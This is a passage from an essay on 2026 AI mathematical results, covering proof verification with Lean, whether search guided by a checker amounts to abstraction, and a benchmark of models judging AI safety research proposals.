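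The evidence for the condition about knowledge is strong. The unit distance proof needed results from a field that few geometers know, and Sauer's trick was already in print. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, says a person would have needed expertise in that field and three unlikely choices of direction to find it. A model trained on almost everything in print already has that expertise.

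The condition about checking is harder to assess, because a checker can help at three stages. It can reward a model during training for correct answers to problems with known solutions, reject mistakes during the search for a proof before later steps depend on them, and convince other people afterwards. Lean may have done all three for the Riemann hypothesis, and Marcus gives it much of the credit. But in its announcement, OpenAI mentions no automatic checker in the discovery of the unit distance proof, which mathematicians checked by reading. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later Lean version of 14,831 lines that still assumes two earlier theorems. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. So a model can find new mathematics without an automatic checker during the search, though it may have needed one in training.

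The two conditions also can't be enough by themselves. The Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle in which every move can be checked exactly, but the models of mid-2025 failed at ten discs. The conditions explain where training can produce strong reasoning better than they explain how far a particular model has progressed.

### Whether search with a checker is abstraction

An empiricist might count these results as evidence for abstraction from experience. The sceptical explanation, that the systems only generate candidates and keep whatever passes, cannot fully explain the Jacobian counterexample. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>172</sup> maps to try. The October results also used little computation, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each. Because a checker can only reject bad candidates, something else has to make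 promising ones far more likely than the rest. In a language model, that is an inductive bias, most of which comes from training. In that sense, the search does depend on abstraction from experience, because the model has to identify when a method from one problem suits another that looks quite different.

This is still a different achievement from continuing a sine wave beyond the data. The axioms of mathematics determine whether a proof is correct, however little the problem resembles earlier ones, but the data don't determine which continuation of the wave is right. Hume drew a similar distinction in the *Enquiry* between relations of ideas, which people can discover by thought alone, and matters of fact, which they can't. The results of 2026 show that learned concepts can guide a search far from the training data. They do not show that a model's guesses about the physical world would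 be reliable that far from the data. They also leave open Zahavy's claim that language models cannot supply new axioms, since every proof here starts from the usual ones.

### Judging research without a checker

Choosing what to work on is a part of research that no program can check. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do as well as the best model about 4% of the time, so even that score is only weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

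Between those two tests, models' mathematical ability rose greatly but their agreement with the experts did not. This supports the ARC Prize Foundation's view that progress depends on exact feedback. But the test is small, and its labels record which projects the experts preferred rather than which turned out well, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right.

Models also need some judgement to do mathematics. Shankar read a record of the reasoning behind the unit distance proof and saw that the model dropped most ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the one that succeeded. Training can reward good judgement much more easily in mathematics than in safety research, because a mathematician can test a promising idea within hours by trying the next few steps, while it may take a year to find out whether a safety research proposal was good.
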